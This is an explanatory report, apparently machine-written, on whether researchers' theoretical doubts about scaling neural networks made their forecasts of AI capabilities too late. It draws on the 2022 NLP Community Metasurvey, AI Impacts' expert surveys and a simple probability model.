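# Did AI researchers' theoretical beliefs shape their capability forecasts?

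## What would it mean for a theory to slow a forecast?

People who forecast AI progress before about 2023 mostly expected it later than it came. In this report, underprediction means forecasting a capability later than it arrives, or giving it a lower probability or score than the outcome warranted. Many researchers believed, on general grounds about language or learning, that making neural networks bigger could not produce reasoning or an understanding of language. That belief is one explanation for underprediction, since it gave them a reason to expect slow progress. The explanation is plausible but leaves out how researchers got from a belief about what a method can do, which has no date, to a forecast with one.

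### Scaling, and why it became a dispute

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training tunes using data. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Scaling means improving these networks by adding computing power (compute), data and parameters while keeping the basic method the same.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published early in 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on web text. They measured each model's loss, a score of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Loss fell along a smooth power law as model size, training data or training compute increased, so long as neither of the other two was a bottleneck. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. The network's shape, such as its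 depth relative to its width, hardly mattered.

Those curves describe prediction error, but a forecaster wants to know what a model with lower error will be able to do. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, made that question pressing. It worked much like its predecessor GPT-2 but had 175 billion parameters against 1.5 billion, and it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern wrote that most people, Gwern included, had not expected the benefits of scaling to continue at that size. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises an October 2020 workshop on GPT-3, where participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and data. Several expected the trend to continue, but the workshop's open questions included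 whether scale would bring causal reasoning, symbolic manipulation and common sense, or whether "different techniques" would be necessary.

By May 2022 people were arguing about this publicly and somewhat heatedly. The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* reported that Nando de Freitas, a lead researcher at the AI company DeepMind, had declared on Twitter that it was "all about scale now" and that the game was over. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable and flexible as people in every area.) The psychologist Gary Marcus answered in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence* that success on a few problems does not guarantee success on all of them, and that the newest systems still made kinds of errors that critics had described in 1988.

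The two men were disputing a *sufficiency claim*, a claim about whether a method can reach a capability at all, with no date attached. Someone's answer may come from a theoretical commitment, which is a general belief about what intelligence or language requires, held before knowing the result in question. An *anti-scaling prior* is a theoretical commitment that implies scaling existing methods will not be enough for a given capability. In practice, priors and evidence are hard to separate. Marcus presents his doubt as based on evidence that very expensive systems have failed, but he had made much the same objections for decades before anyone built those systems.

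### The grounds for doubt

One ground for a slower forecast is the view that, to handle language well, a system needs explicit representations of how phrases nest inside phrases. Christopher Manning, a Stanford specialist in language processing, defended a version of this view in a 2018 discussion with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's best-known AI researcher. According to the moderator's account, *Deep Learning, Structure and Innate Priors* (See, 2018), Manning held that language is recursive and so the architecture should be too, and that structure lets a system learn more from less data. LeCun called structure a "necessary evil" that better learning methods might make obsolete. Manning granted that simple systems with huge amounts of data and compute could succeed, but objected that they did so superficially and inefficiently.

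A broader ground concerns inductive biases, the assumptions built into a learning system that favour some solutions over others before it sees data. Every learner needs some, because many different functions fit any finite set of examples equally well. Image-recognition networks, for example, are commonly built to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, argued that more data and compute are "important but insufficient without additional inductive biases", and proposed several modelled on conscious human thought, including the assumption that high-level variables act as causes. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, had drawn on cognitive science to make a related argument that truly human-like machines would need causal models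 of the world, intuitive theories of physics and psychology, and the ability to compose new concepts from old ones.

Goyal and Bengio also concede that more data can compensate for weak built-in assumptions, or inductive biases, which they liken to "training data in disguise", although the amount needed may be exponentially larger. This matters for forecasting because it suggests that a missing inductive bias increases the amount of data a capability requires without necessarily putting it out of reach.

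The third ground is the most purely theoretical. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. They argue that a system trained only on text sees just the form, so it cannot learn the relation. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two stranded English speakers and learns to predict replies well enough to pass for one of them in small talk. When the other speaker is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never connected a word to a thing, and on this argument more text would not change that.

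Two features of the argument limit what it implies about progress. It covers only systems that learn from form alone, and Bender and Koller accept that photographs, interaction or suitably labelled datasets might supply what is missing. Much of it also concerns whether a system understands rather than what it will do. They do expect the octopus to fail a sensitive enough test, but they also say that if translation systems trained without any paired texts became accurate, accurate translation might not require understanding. Someone could accept everything they say about meaning and still forecast high scores on most benchmarks. Tamkin and colleagues describe some participants who took nearly that position, suggesting that whether GPT-3 understands language may be irrelevant to how well it performs.

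Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (March 2019) counts against all three grounds. Sutton sees the same pattern throughout seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a domain into a system, which helps at first and then plateaus, and a general method that uses far more computation overtakes it. In 1997 massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go some twenty years later, and Sutton also finds the pattern in speech recognition and computer vision. If that history is a fair sample, anti-scaling priors have a poor record.

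Sutton's cases may not be a fair sample, since he picked them himself, and Marcus calls the essay nearly right about the past but dubious as a prediction. Sutton also claims less than the essay's reputation suggests. He favours search and learning as broad families of method, but he does not say that the methods of 2019 would suffice for anything, and he gives no dates. By his account, learning through self-play mattered in Go, as well as faster computers. A reader could therefore fully accept the bitter lesson and still think that several discoveries lay ahead.

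### From a claim about methods to a date

A capability forecast is a date, probability or score stated in advance for something AI systems will be able to do. An exchange from June 2022 includes both dated forecasts and predictions about method. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, the blogger Scott Alexander gave probabilities for five propositions. Two had dates. For example, he gave a 66% chance that a language model that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning would arrive before 2030. The other three were about method, including a 40% chance that the first AGI would involve no further paradigm shift. Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that there was a 90% chance the field needed such a shift, and a less than 20% chance that scaling the existing kinds of network would be enough for AGI and reliable reasoning. He described an earlier set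 of his predictions as "tied not to time but to architecture".

Alexander, the defender of scaling in this exchange, thought AGI would more likely than not require another paradigm shift, but he also expected good practical reasoning within eight years. These views are compatible, partly because the two targets differ and partly because the need for new ideas does not determine how long they will take.

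A little arithmetic makes the connection exact. Take one capability and one future year, t. Let p be a forecaster's probability that existing methods suffice for the capability. Let a be the chance that it arrives by year t if they do suffice; this is below 1, because a sufficient method still needs hardware, money and time. Let b be the chance that it arrives by year t if existing methods fall short and someone has to find new ideas. Then:

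P(capability by t) = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose a is 0.8 and b is 0.3. A doubter, with p at 0.2, gets 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40. A believer, with p at 0.8, gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. Now suppose both expect new ideas to come quickly, so that b is 0.7.

| New ideas expected | a | b | Doubter (p = 0.2) | Believer (p = 0.8) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
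| Quickly | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.06 |

The theoretical disagreement is just as wide in the second row, but the forecasts are almost the same. The formula can be rearranged as b + p × (a − b), so if two people agree on a and b, their forecasts differ by the difference in their p multiplied by (a − b). That is 0.6 × 0.5 in the first row and 0.6 × 0.1 in the second. Doubt about scaling therefore slows a forecast only if the doubter expects the missing ideas to take longer than scaling would have taken. If b were larger than a, doubt would speed the forecast up. That view is unusual but coherent; someone could hold it if they thought the hardware for brute scaling was decades away and a better algorithm might turn up next year.

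The effect of theory on a forecast also depends on the year chosen. For any hard capability, a and b are both close to zero for next year, and both may be close to one for a date a century off. The effect should be largest somewhere in between, so a survey about only the very near or very distant future could miss it.

Different grounds for doubt also imply different values of b. If the problem is that text alone lacks a connection to the world, developers can start adding images at once. OpenAI released DALL-E, a version of GPT-3 trained on images and text, within months of the October 2020 workshop. Someone whose only objection was Bender and Koller's therefore had little reason to forecast a long delay. Goyal and Bengio, by contrast, wrote that how to implement their proposed biases efficiently and combine them in a single system was still largely an open question. That seems to imply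 a longer delay, though they didn't say how many years it would take.

We also can't infer a person's theory from their forecast. A firm believer in scaling (p = 0.9) who thinks it will be slow and expensive, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, arrives at 0.28, a slower forecast than the doubter's 0.40.

Another problem is that p depends on what counts as an existing method. Marcus pointed out that if the first AGI were half language model and half symbolic system, both camps could claim credit for it. He would call it a paradigm shift if a language model became one component of a larger system, with a memory it can read and write; others might call that engineering. Under a narrow definition, more people count as doubters, but the "new ideas" they are waiting for include modest changes that could come soon, so p falls and b rises. Two people who expect the same things over the next ten years can therefore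 give different answers to the sufficiency question.

### The study that would test it

The ideal test would ask the same people, before anyone knew the results, how likely a clearly described family of methods is to suffice for a specific capability, and then how likely that capability is to arrive by each of several dates. They would also give a and b separately, to show whether the doubt affects the forecast. Years later, the researchers would score all the answers.

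Detecting a habit of forecasting too low requires scoring forecasts of dozens of capabilities. A standard penalty for a forecast is the squared distance between it and the outcome. If the capability in the first row of the table arrives on time, the doubter's penalty is 0.36 and the believer's is 0.09. If it doesn't, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.49. Neither result would prove either forecaster wrong, because an event with a 40% chance happens fairly often.

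The list should include some capabilities that the theory has no bearing on. If doubters are just as slow on those, general caution is the better explanation. The theory can account for underprediction only if doubters forecast later than believers, the difference comes from low values of p combined with low values of b, and the believers' forecasts were closer to what happened. If believers also underpredicted by a wide margin, their error would need some other cause.

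Existing studies each cover only part of this design. The largest study of theoretical beliefs among them is the NLP Community Metasurvey (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022), in which Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked natural language processing researchers whether existing techniques, scaled up with any resources that could exist this century, would solve practically any important problem in their field.

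## What did the 2022 survey of language researchers show?

Michael and colleagues ran their survey in May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3 and about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so respondents had already seen a good deal of what scaling could do. Only 17% agreed that scaling would be enough to solve practically any important problem in natural language processing (NLP). This gives only limited support to the idea that researchers' theories lowered their forecasts, because the question's wording made agreement hard and the survey never asked when AI systems would gain any particular capability.

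### Who took the survey

The survey took about 20 minutes and consisted mostly of 32 statements that people in the field were already debating. Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each one. Michael and colleagues deliberately left out a neutral option and told respondents to choose a weak answer if they leaned even slightly one way. Anyone who couldn't choose could answer that they knew too little, that the question was ill-posed, or that they preferred not to say. Fewer than 20% did so on any statement, and the published percentages exclude them. An agreement rate of 17% therefore means that 17% of those who took a side agreed, whether weakly or fully.

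After each group of statements, respondents also predicted what share of the community would agree, choosing from five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). Michael and colleagues borrowed this idea from surveys of philosophers to find out where researchers misjudged one another's views.

Of the 480 people who finished the survey, the results cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional society. Michael and colleagues counted 6,323 people who met that condition, so the results cover about 5% of that group.

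The 327 respondents weren't a random sample, so the usual margin of error, about 4 percentage points on a figure of 17%, doesn't apply. Michael and colleagues recruited through Twitter, mailing lists, personal emails and flyers at the ACL's conference in Dublin, and 37% of respondents had heard of the survey on Twitter. US residents made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, while people in Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members.

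Only 22% of respondents worked in industry, compared with 73% in academia, although private companies were leading the work on scaling. Samuel Bowman, one of the survey's authors, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the people in industry who did much of the early scaling work had never been closely engaged with academic NLP, whose researchers saw them as outsiders. The survey probably missed many of them, so it is decent evidence about academics who publish on language but poorer evidence about the people who were building the largest models.

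### What respondents believed

The statement about scaling is very strong. Respondents judged whether "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques", given any compute and data "that could come to exist this century", would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Someone who expected scaling to solve all but one of the important problems should have disagreed.

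A researcher could disagree with the statement and still think scaling is very likely to solve any single problem. Suppose a researcher has ten important problems in mind and thinks scaling has an 85% chance of solving each one, independently of the others. The chance that it solves all ten is 0.85 to the power of 10, or about 20%. Real problems aren't independent, since whatever lets scaling solve one would probably help with others, so the chance of solving all ten would be higher in practice. Even so, we can't use 17% as a value for p, the probability that existing methods suffice for a given capability, because it is the share of respondents who leaned towards an extreme version of the claim.

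These are the results that bear most closely on scaling and theory:

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling existing techniques can solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
| Some important problems will need explicit linguistic structure | 50% | 38% |
| Some important problems will need expert-designed inductive biases | 51% | 37% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |
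| A model that also has images or other data could understand language | 67% | 60% |
| Text-only tests can measure understanding | 36% | 47% |
| Recent large-scale work is a significant step toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |

The statements about linguistic structure and inductive biases are much easier to agree with than the one about scaling, because each is true if even one problem needs what it describes. Yet only about half of respondents agreed with them. The other half took the rather bold view that no important problem would need explicit linguistic structure.

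These views were only loosely connected. About 83% of respondents rejected the statement about scaling and 50% thought linguistic structure necessary, so at least 33% must have doubted scaling without thinking structure necessary. Likewise, at least 32% must have doubted scaling without thinking expert inductive biases necessary. (These figures are approximate because different people opted out of different statements.) Everyone who doubted scaling could have held at least one of the two theories only if no more than about 18% of respondents held both. If the two theories were unrelated, about a quarter would have held both. Michael and colleagues found that opinions on them tended to go together, so the overlap was probably larger still. Some respondents therefore probably doubted scaling and held neither theory.

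Answers to another question hint at what such people thought was missing. When asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, 33% of respondents chose "problem formulation and task design", the most popular answer. At most 27% chose hardware and data scaling, which respondents had expected to be the most popular. A researcher who thinks the field has chosen the wrong tasks may have no theory of intelligence and no particular reason to expect a long delay.

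Two of the survey's statements relate to Bender and Koller's argument that a system could not learn meaning from text alone, though photographs or interaction might help. In the survey, 67% of respondents thought a model that also had other kinds of data could understand language, while 51% thought a text-only model could, so at least 16% seem to have held a similar position. Another third doubted that even a model with other kinds of data could understand language. Both statements favored the models by specifying enough data and computing power and by requiring understanding only "in some non-trivial sense", a phrase respondents could interpret for themselves.

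Respondents' opinions about understanding may be a poor guide to the performance they expected. Only 36% of respondents thought that text-only tests could measure understanding even in principle. At least 15% must therefore have thought that a text-only model could understand language but that no text-only test could measure how well. For someone with that view, forecasting test scores is separate from judging understanding.

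The result on AGI is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that theoretical doubts led researchers to forecast slow progress. Of the respondents, 57% saw recent large-scale work as a significant step toward AGI, while only 17% thought scaling would solve everything in their own field, so at least 40% held the first view and rejected the second. Alexander took a similar position in his exchange with Marcus that June. These respondents doubted that existing methods were enough, but their answers don't show that they expected progress to be slow.

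Respondents also predicted, on average, that 47% of their colleagues would agree about scaling, which was 30 points too high and the largest error in the survey. The method may account for some of this error. People who don't know what their colleagues think tend to choose the middle range, and Michael and colleagues counted each range as its midpoint, so such guesses pull the average toward 50%. Respondents may also have imagined more people from industry taking part. But if they did believe that nearly half the field favored scaling, simple conformity is a poor explanation for their doubts, because they thought they were disagreeing with much of their own community.

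The 83% can't be judged right or wrong, because the statement has no deadline before the end of the century and depends on what counted as an established technique in 2022. In a July 2023 revision of their paper, Michael and colleagues observed that more training data had brought further gains, but that the best models also used new techniques, such as Constitutional AI. This training method replaces some human feedback with the model's own feedback, guided by written principles. People who doubted scaling in 2022 and people who believed in it could disagree about whether such methods are the missing ideas or refinements of existing techniques.

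### Which beliefs went together

Agreement rates don't show whether the same people held several related beliefs. To find out, Michael and colleagues calculated Spearman correlations, which measure how closely two rankings agree, from −1 (opposite) to +1 (identical). They ranked respondents on each statement from disagree to agree and treated opting out as a middle position. Excluding the people who opted out made almost no difference.

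The belief that a text-only model could understand language went with several others:

| Compared with the belief that a text-only model could understand language | Correlation | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Recent large-scale work is a significant step toward AGI | +0.42 | 18% |
| Some important problems will need explicit linguistic structure | −0.38 | 14% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | −0.35 | 12% |
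| Scaling existing techniques can solve practically any important problem | +0.30 | 9% |

Correlations this large are unlikely to be due to chance. With 327 respondents, a correlation above 0.11 or below -0.11 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The 32 statements make 496 pairs, so about 25 pairs would reach significance by chance even if the beliefs were all unrelated, but few of those correlations would be close to 0.30.

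Squaring a rank correlation gives the share of the variation in ranks on one statement that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. Respondents' views on understanding account for about 18% of the variation in their views on progress toward AGI and about 9% of the variation in their views on scaling. Most of the variation must have other sources, including hasty answers and different readings of the same words.

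Squaring a correlation can also make a substantial difference look trivial. Michael and colleagues report that 74% of people who thought AGI should be a priority for NLP researchers saw recent work as a significant step toward it, compared with 37% of those who didn't think it should be a priority. If we treat these as yes-or-no answers, the correlation is about 0.37 and its square about 14%, yet the first group was twice as likely as the second to see significant progress.

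Answers to single questions are also noisy. If people would answer somewhat differently on another day, their underlying beliefs correlate more strongly than their answers do. Suppose each of two questions has a reliability of 0.7, meaning that answers on two occasions would correlate at 0.7. An observed correlation of 0.42 between the two questions would then correspond to an underlying correlation of 0.42 ÷ 0.7, or 0.60. Michael and colleagues report no repeat measurement, so the right correction is unknown, but the underlying correlations are probably somewhat higher than the published ones.

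The agreement rates limit how well views on understanding could predict views on scaling. In the survey, 51% of respondents agreed that text-only models could understand language, and 17% agreed with the strong claim for scaling. Even if everyone in the second group was also in the first, two-thirds of those who thought models could understand language did not agree with the scaling claim.

The most relevant correlations are those between doubts about scaling and belief in linguistic structure or expert inductive biases. These statements were all in the same group, and the survey paper printed figures only for correlations between statements in different groups, showing the rest as shades on a coloured grid. Michael and colleagues do report that correlations tended to be stronger within groups, so these may well be higher than the ones in the table.

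Michael and colleagues write that respondents don't divide cleanly into two camps, although they suggest that the correlations point to "LM optimist" and "LM pessimist" positions (LM stands for language model). Their principal component analysis supports this. The method finds the weighted combination of answers on which respondents differ most, then the combination that captures as much of the remaining differences as possible, and so on. They applied it to 101 facts about each respondent, including the answers to the 32 statements and details such as location and job.

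The first component, labelled "Scaling Maximalism", accounted for 11.7% of the total variance. People who scored high on it tended to think that language models could understand language, with or without images, that the field did not focus too much on scale, and that linguistic structure was unnecessary. They were also less worried about the carbon footprint of large models. If all 101 facts varied equally and were unrelated, each component would account for about 1%, so this is a real pattern. The total includes variation in things like location and job, so the pattern probably accounts for a larger share of the variation in opinion alone.

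Even so, the field was far from split in two. The next three components accounted for 5.5%, 5.2% and 4.0% of the variance, and it took 34 components to reach 80%. Michael and colleagues warn that sorting researchers into a few camps, such as pro-scale and anti-scale, would miss a lot of disagreement within each camp.

The label "Scaling Maximalism" is also too strong for what the component measures. The statement that scaling could solve practically any important problem is not among the five items most strongly associated with the component, perhaps because so few people agreed with it that the answers varied little. Someone could therefore score high on the component and still reject the view it is named after. The component seems to measure general favorability toward large language models, and it mixes views about what they can do with views about whether the field should be building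 them.

Liam Dugan, a PhD student at the University of Pennsylvania who took the survey, told Quanta Magazine that it showed sides forming. As he remembers it, there was a linguistic side that distrusted language models, a group in the middle, and a "completely crazy side" that believed scaling would lead to general intelligence. He dismissed that last group until ChatGPT came out. He may be right about the people who argued most, but they weren't typical. If theory led researchers in general to forecast slower progress, it must have influenced the many who held a mixture of these views.

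### The missing dates

None of the 32 statements was about when a system would be able to do something. The survey therefore measures respondents' beliefs about methods but contains no capability forecasts to compare them with. Michael and colleagues could have added one question about the probability that a language model would pass a particular test by 2025. With 327 respondents, even a weak connection between doubts about scaling and low probabilities would have shown up.

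Several statements did include dates, but they are poor substitutes for capability forecasts. Two were about an "NLP winter," in which funding and job opportunities would fall by at least half from their peak. Among respondents, 30% agreed that one would come within ten years, though only 7% agreed outright, and 62% agreed that one would come within thirty.

People who expected very slow progress and people who expected very fast progress could both have predicted an NLP winter. Some respondents may have meant that progress would be slow. Michael and colleagues point out that others may have expected a few rich companies to monopolise the work, or NLP to stop being distinct from the rest of AI, and rapid progress could cause either. Iz Beltagy, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Quanta Magazine that people at a leading conference a week after ChatGPT's release were asking whether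 it would be the last NLP conference. They were afraid because a machine had suddenly become good at the problems they worked on.

Some 61% of respondents also thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would draw clear inspiration from specific, non-trivial results of the past 50 years in linguistics or cognitive science. This surprised Michael and colleagues, who thought the most-cited systems of 2022 took little from those fields beyond rough notions of neurons, attention and tokens, all more than 50 years old.

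Citations are a bad measure of capability. Researchers may cite a system because it is free to use or easy to study, and the most-cited systems of 2030 could be several years old. But this is the only statement that gives some indication of how soon respondents expected new ideas to arrive. At least 44% must have both doubted the strong claim for scaling and expected linguistics or cognitive science to shape a leading system within eight years. People who expect the missing ideas soon have a high b in the earlier formula, so their doubts about scaling would make their forecasts only slightly later. This is weak evidence, because an influential idea need not be the one that solves the problem, but it doesn't suggest that the doubters expected a long wait.

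The remaining items with a timeframe are even vaguer. For instance, 73% agreed that automation by AI could "plausibly" change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some people use "plausibly" for anything possible, and others only for things they expect. The end of the century is also so far off that doubters and believers might give much the same answer. In their revised paper, Michael and colleagues say it is unclear whether combining NLP researchers' opinions on such questions gives a reliable forecast.

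Some researchers have since recalled how their views of language models related to what they expected the models to do. Raymond Mooney, who directs an AI laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, told Quanta Magazine that he still considers the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, conceptually the wrong model for language. He hadn't realised that such a model could do "amazing things" with a lot of training data. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, recalled setting out to show that GPT-3 had only memorised its impressive answers. He expected it to fail his logic questions, but after several attempts he had to admit to his group that it was "much more than a party trick".

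In both cases a belief about how the system worked seems to have led directly to an expectation that was too low, as the explanation under test requires. Bowman's account suggests that this was common. He remembers a background assumption that transformers would not get much better than BERT, Google's 2018 language model, without new breakthroughs. However, these are recollections from years later by people who knew how things had turned out, and none includes a probability written down at the time. They show that theory misled some researchers, but not how many.

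### What the raw answers could add

The individual responses might settle some smaller questions, such as how many people doubted scaling without holding either of the theories about structure and inductive bias, how many doubters disagreed only weakly, and whether doubters were more likely to predict an NLP winter. But Michael and colleagues promised respondents that they would publish only statistical aggregates, to protect their anonymity. The consent form allows them to share data without identifying details with other researchers, but there seems to be no published reanalysis. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), an interview study of NLP researchers, cites some of the survey's main results as background.

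Even the full data would contain no capability forecasts. Someone would have to add them, perhaps by finding dated predictions from respondents who agreed to give their names. Only the survey's investigators could do that, because they promised to remove email addresses before sharing the data. People who publish predictions are also unlikely to be typical of the 327 respondents.

A later survey has the same gap, although its data are more open. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) collected and released 303 complete responses from November 2024 to January 2025. They recruited in much the same way as Michael and colleagues, but from a wider range of fields, including neuroscience and cognitive science. Two years after ChatGPT's release, only 29% of respondents agreed that current systems based on large language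 models were intelligent, and 59% said the systems lacked reasoning. Respondents were less sceptical about future systems built on similar technology.

We can't compare the 29% with the 51% who in 2022 thought a text-only model could understand language, because the questions and the people were different. The 29% does show that many researchers still would not call the systems intelligent after those systems had surprised much of the field, so a researcher can have a low opinion of what a system is without making a low forecast of what it will do. Højer and colleagues did not ask for dates either, and they note that surveys asking when AGI will arrive pay little attention to what respondents mean by intelligence.

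## Do surveys that ask for dates find slower forecasts among people who doubt scaling?

None of the main surveys of AI researchers reports separate dates for people who doubt scaling and people who believe in it. Most collected either dates or views about methods, and the few that covered both didn't publish the comparison. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes mainly from groups of researchers who probably held different theoretical beliefs but also differed in other ways. Their forecasts differ by around ten years, which is less than forecasts change when the question is reworded.

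### Surveys that asked for dates

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the longest series of these surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey and compares its results with those from 2016 and 2022. The respondents had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. The main question was when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person gave three years, each paired with a probability that HLMI would be feasible by then. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves.

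| Survey | Answers about HLMI | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | Wait for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2025 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 461 | 2029 | 2060 | 38 years |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 24 years |

AI Impacts ran another wave of its survey in 2024, but the *FAQ* on its methods lists the results as coming soon. In early 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND.

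One question in the 2023 survey is nearly about theory. Respondents estimated how much less progress AI research would have made over the past decade if one of five inputs had been halved: researchers' effort, the fall in the price of computing, work on training data, funding, or progress in algorithms. On average, they thought that cheaper computing had mattered most, and algorithms and researchers' effort least.

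People who credit computing power with most past progress might be more likely to expect scaling to keep working, so splitting the HLMI dates by these answers would be a rough test. Grace and colleagues don't report that split, but anyone could attempt it, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) links to the full set of anonymised responses. The test would be rough partly because a person can believe that computing power drove the last decade of progress and also that it is about to stop helping. Grace and colleagues also found suspiciously many answers of 0% and 100%, which suggests to them that some respondents misunderstood the question.

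The survey compared forecast dates by seniority and found that neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect. If mainly older researchers trained on other methods doubted scaling, the veterans should have given later dates. But the median respondent had worked in their area for only five years, so the survey included few people who had started before neural networks became dominant in the field.

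The closest thing to a split by subfield comes from a change in whom AI Impacts surveyed. In 2016 and 2022 it invited only authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two mainly machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added four venues, including AAAI and IJCAI, which also publish a good deal of work on logic, planning and other approaches. Where Grace and colleagues checked, the NeurIPS and ICML authors had much the same opinions as the whole sample. This is some evidence against large differences between research traditions, but the whole sample includes the NeurIPS and ICML authors, so the comparison understates any difference between them and the other respondents.

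Respondents who took their first degree in Asia did expect HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, but nothing in the survey links this difference to views on scaling.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, ran a similar survey in late 2019, again with NeurIPS and ICML authors. They set a slightly easier target for human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which was machines that can together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 289 respondents gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. To try to explain why some people gave later dates than others, Zhang and colleagues considered gender, time since first degree, region, citations, workplace, conference, familiarity with AI safety and how good or bad people expected HLMI to be. They did not consider people's views on what intelligence requires or whether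 existing methods would be enough.

Almost nothing in that list predicted the dates, and Zhang and colleagues warn that none of their results would remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out large differences. Workplace, for example, might separate academic doubters from the industry researchers who were scaling up models. Academics expected to wait about 9% longer than others, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 22% shorter to 53% longer. A difference of 20 years on a 40-year forecast could therefore have gone undetected.

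Each respondent also forecast three nearer milestones from a list that included folding laundry, writing a bestselling novel and winning a hacking competition. People who gave later dates for human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) did not tend to give later dates for these milestones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* similarly found, in a different group, that people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the coming year's progress about as accurately as people who expected it later.

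A belief that made people pessimistic about AI in general should have led them to predict later dates for both HLMI and specific milestones. Perhaps theoretical doubts affect only forecasts of HLMI, and people judge specific tasks by recent results. If so, the doubts might explain late dates for HLMI but not why people underpredicted particular capabilities. However, Zhang and colleagues had only three milestones per person, so they could easily have missed a weak connection.

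Changes between 2016 and 2019 fit the same reading. The forecast date for an AI-written New York Times bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that new language models may be the reason. When they analysed both surveys in the same way, the date for HLMI hardly moved, from 2058 to 2060. A researcher who thought language models impressive but irrelevant to general intelligence would have changed their forecasts in this way. But part of the change may come from the questions. In 2016 half the respondents gave probabilities for milestones 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, whereas in 2019 the corresponding periods were 1, 5 and 10 years, which may have led people to give earlier dates.

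### Groups that probably differed in theory

Two surveys compared people from different conferences, which is the closest anyone has come to comparing dates between theoretical camps. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a lower bar than the one AI Impacts set.

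| Group | Respondents | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on AGI | 72 | 2040 |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 2050 |
| Authors among the 100 most cited in AI | 29 | 2050 |

The overall median was 2040, the same as in the AGI group. Walsh (2017) pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that the AGI group was the largest and had been the most eager to take part, while only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the most-cited researchers.

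The 43 philosophers and theorists expected a wait eight years longer than the 72 AGI researchers did. Individual answers were spread over many decades, so with groups this small the gap could easily be chance. The most-cited authors gave a slightly later date than the philosophers and theorists, so a special interest in theory doesn't seem to have made forecasts unusually late.

Belief in scaling probably doesn't explain the AGI group's early dates either. Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most to reaching the target. Nearly half of all respondents chose cognitive science, more than chose neural networks, faster hardware or large datasets. This was more than seven years before GPT-3, and many people at AGI conferences were designing whole architectures for the mind. They may well have thought existing methods had a low chance of being enough (a low p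 in the formula from the first section) and still expected the missing ideas within a few decades (a high b). If so, the most optimistic group in the survey consisted largely of people who thought AI needed new ideas.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed attendees of ICML, IJCAI and a joint conference on human-level AI in the summer of 2018. Every forecast differed between conferences by a statistically significant amount, and attendees of the human-level AI conference gave the earliest dates and expressed the least uncertainty. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked how important computing power is for AI research, so their data include both dates and something close to a view on scaling.

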